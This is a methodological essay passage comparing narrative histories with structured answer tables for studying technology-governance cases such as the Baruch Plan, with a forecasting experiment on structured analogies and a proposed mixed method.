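George and Bennett accept that turning a detailed history into general categories loses information, including some of what made the case unique. They consider this a problem only if it undermines the validity of the researcher's conclusions. This is sensible, but it means that readers can judge a table only against the conclusions drawn from it. The eight answers on the Baruch Plan are enough to support the claim that an arrangement with inspectors can fail to attract a leading power, but not the claim that inspectors caused the refusal, because they leave out the order of concessions and Stalin's commitment to his own bomb.

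Contingency is harder to recover from an answer table, where a near-certain outcome looks the same as a lucky one. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that international control failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. They say better policymaking would probably not have saved it, and that changing the result would have taken something like Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength. According to Ord, the American bomb might have come too late for the war if a few people had acted differently. The researcher could note how easily each result might have gone the other way, but she would have low confidence in most of those notes.

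Narratives also have a false precision. Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from one history, though they sensibly rely less on its outcome than on the many decisions along the way. Even so, one lesson, to "look for officials near retirement" as champions of idealistic policies, rests on Stimson and possibly Secretary of State Byrnes. Testing it requires asking a standard question about the career stage of leading supporters in other cases.

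### An experiment with structured analogies

Few researchers have tested whether more structure leads to better judgements about history. The closest experiment is about forecasting. For a 2007 article on a method they called structured analogies, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts and a list of decisions the parties might have made. The experts named similar conflicts they knew about, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the listed decisions. An administrator then used a fixed rule to turn those answers into a forecast, so the experts did not make the final judgement.

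| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts who thought of at least two and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The gain in accuracy from 32 to 46 per cent is worth having, although more than half of the method's forecasts were still wrong. The 60 per cent figure needs more caution, because experts who could recall two analogies, one of them from their own experience, may have been better forecasters to begin with. Having experts work together did not improve accuracy.

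The experiment bears only indirectly on technology governance. The experts chose their own analogies and rated overall similarity, whereas structured focused comparison fixes the cases and questions in advance. They were compared with experts using unaided judgement, not with historians who had spent months on one case. The conflicts had known outcomes, and several were of familiar kinds, such as industrial disputes, but nobody has direct experience of governing a technology like advanced AI through to a known result. The experts also had to choose one decision from a short list, which is a different task from explaining why treaties hold.

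A closer test would give two groups of analysts the same sources on six arrangements. One group would write narratives, the other would fill in an answer table, and both would then forecast how a seventh arrangement turned out. The seventh would have to be obscure, because experts would recognise a well-known one, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if it were disguised.

### A short narrative followed by standard answers

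Structured comparison and narrative combine well. Zaidi and Dafoe come close to doing this when they give a short chronology, summarize seven proposals, and then draw nine lessons, each supported by its own piece of history. A researcher could make such a study comparable with others by writing up every case in four steps.

1. Write a dated narrative of 500 to 1,000 words before answering any question, so that the questions do not decide what goes into it.
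2. Give the standard answers, each with a confidence mark and a reference to the part of the narrative or the source that supports it.
3. List what mattered in the narrative but fits none of the questions.
4. When all the cases are finished, compare these lists. If the same item appears in two or more cases, consider making it a standard question and go back to the others.

For the Baruch Plan, the third step would produce four items, and each suggests a question that makes sense for other cases.

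| Missing from the standard answers | Possible new question |
|---|---|
| The order of concessions | What did each party have to give up first, and what last? |
| Secrecy inside governments | Which officials lacked information that the decision depended on? |
| Doubts about sincerity | What did the main governments say in private about wanting an agreement? |
| The brief opening for radical ideas | How long did leading governments treat the proposal as possible, and what ended that period? |

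The question about concessions would probably be worth adding. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons immediately gave up the right to build them, while those with weapons promised only to negotiate about disarmament, with no deadline. The question about secrecy would usefully lead the researcher to check, in the germ-weapons case, whether the Soviet diplomats who defended the convention knew about Biopreparat. But adding all four questions would bring the total to twelve for four cases, making chance matches more likely. The researcher should add those that serve her objective and leave the others in the narratives.

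A full narrative works better when the subject is a single rare episode, when nobody yet knows which questions to ask, or when the reader needs to understand how a decision came about. A diplomat about to propose controls on AI would learn more from an account of how Baruch's appointment changed the American offer than from any set of answers to standard questions. Narrative is also better for disputes about motives, which depend on who said what to whom and when.

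Asking the same questions of every case works better than narrative for choosing between institutional designs, for checking whether a lesson from a famous case holds elsewhere, and for research by several authors or over many years. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest further studies of the naval treaties of the 1920s, the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the 1932 disarmament conference. If three historians each studied one of these using the same questions, their answers could be compared in one table.

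The mixed form takes more work than either method alone, since the researcher has to write a narrative and answer the standard questions for each case. It is worth doing when there are about three to ten cases and the conclusions will influence policy. With many more cases, writing a narrative for each becomes impractical, but the researcher can write narratives for the cases that fit the pattern worst, where the standard answers are most likely to have missed something.
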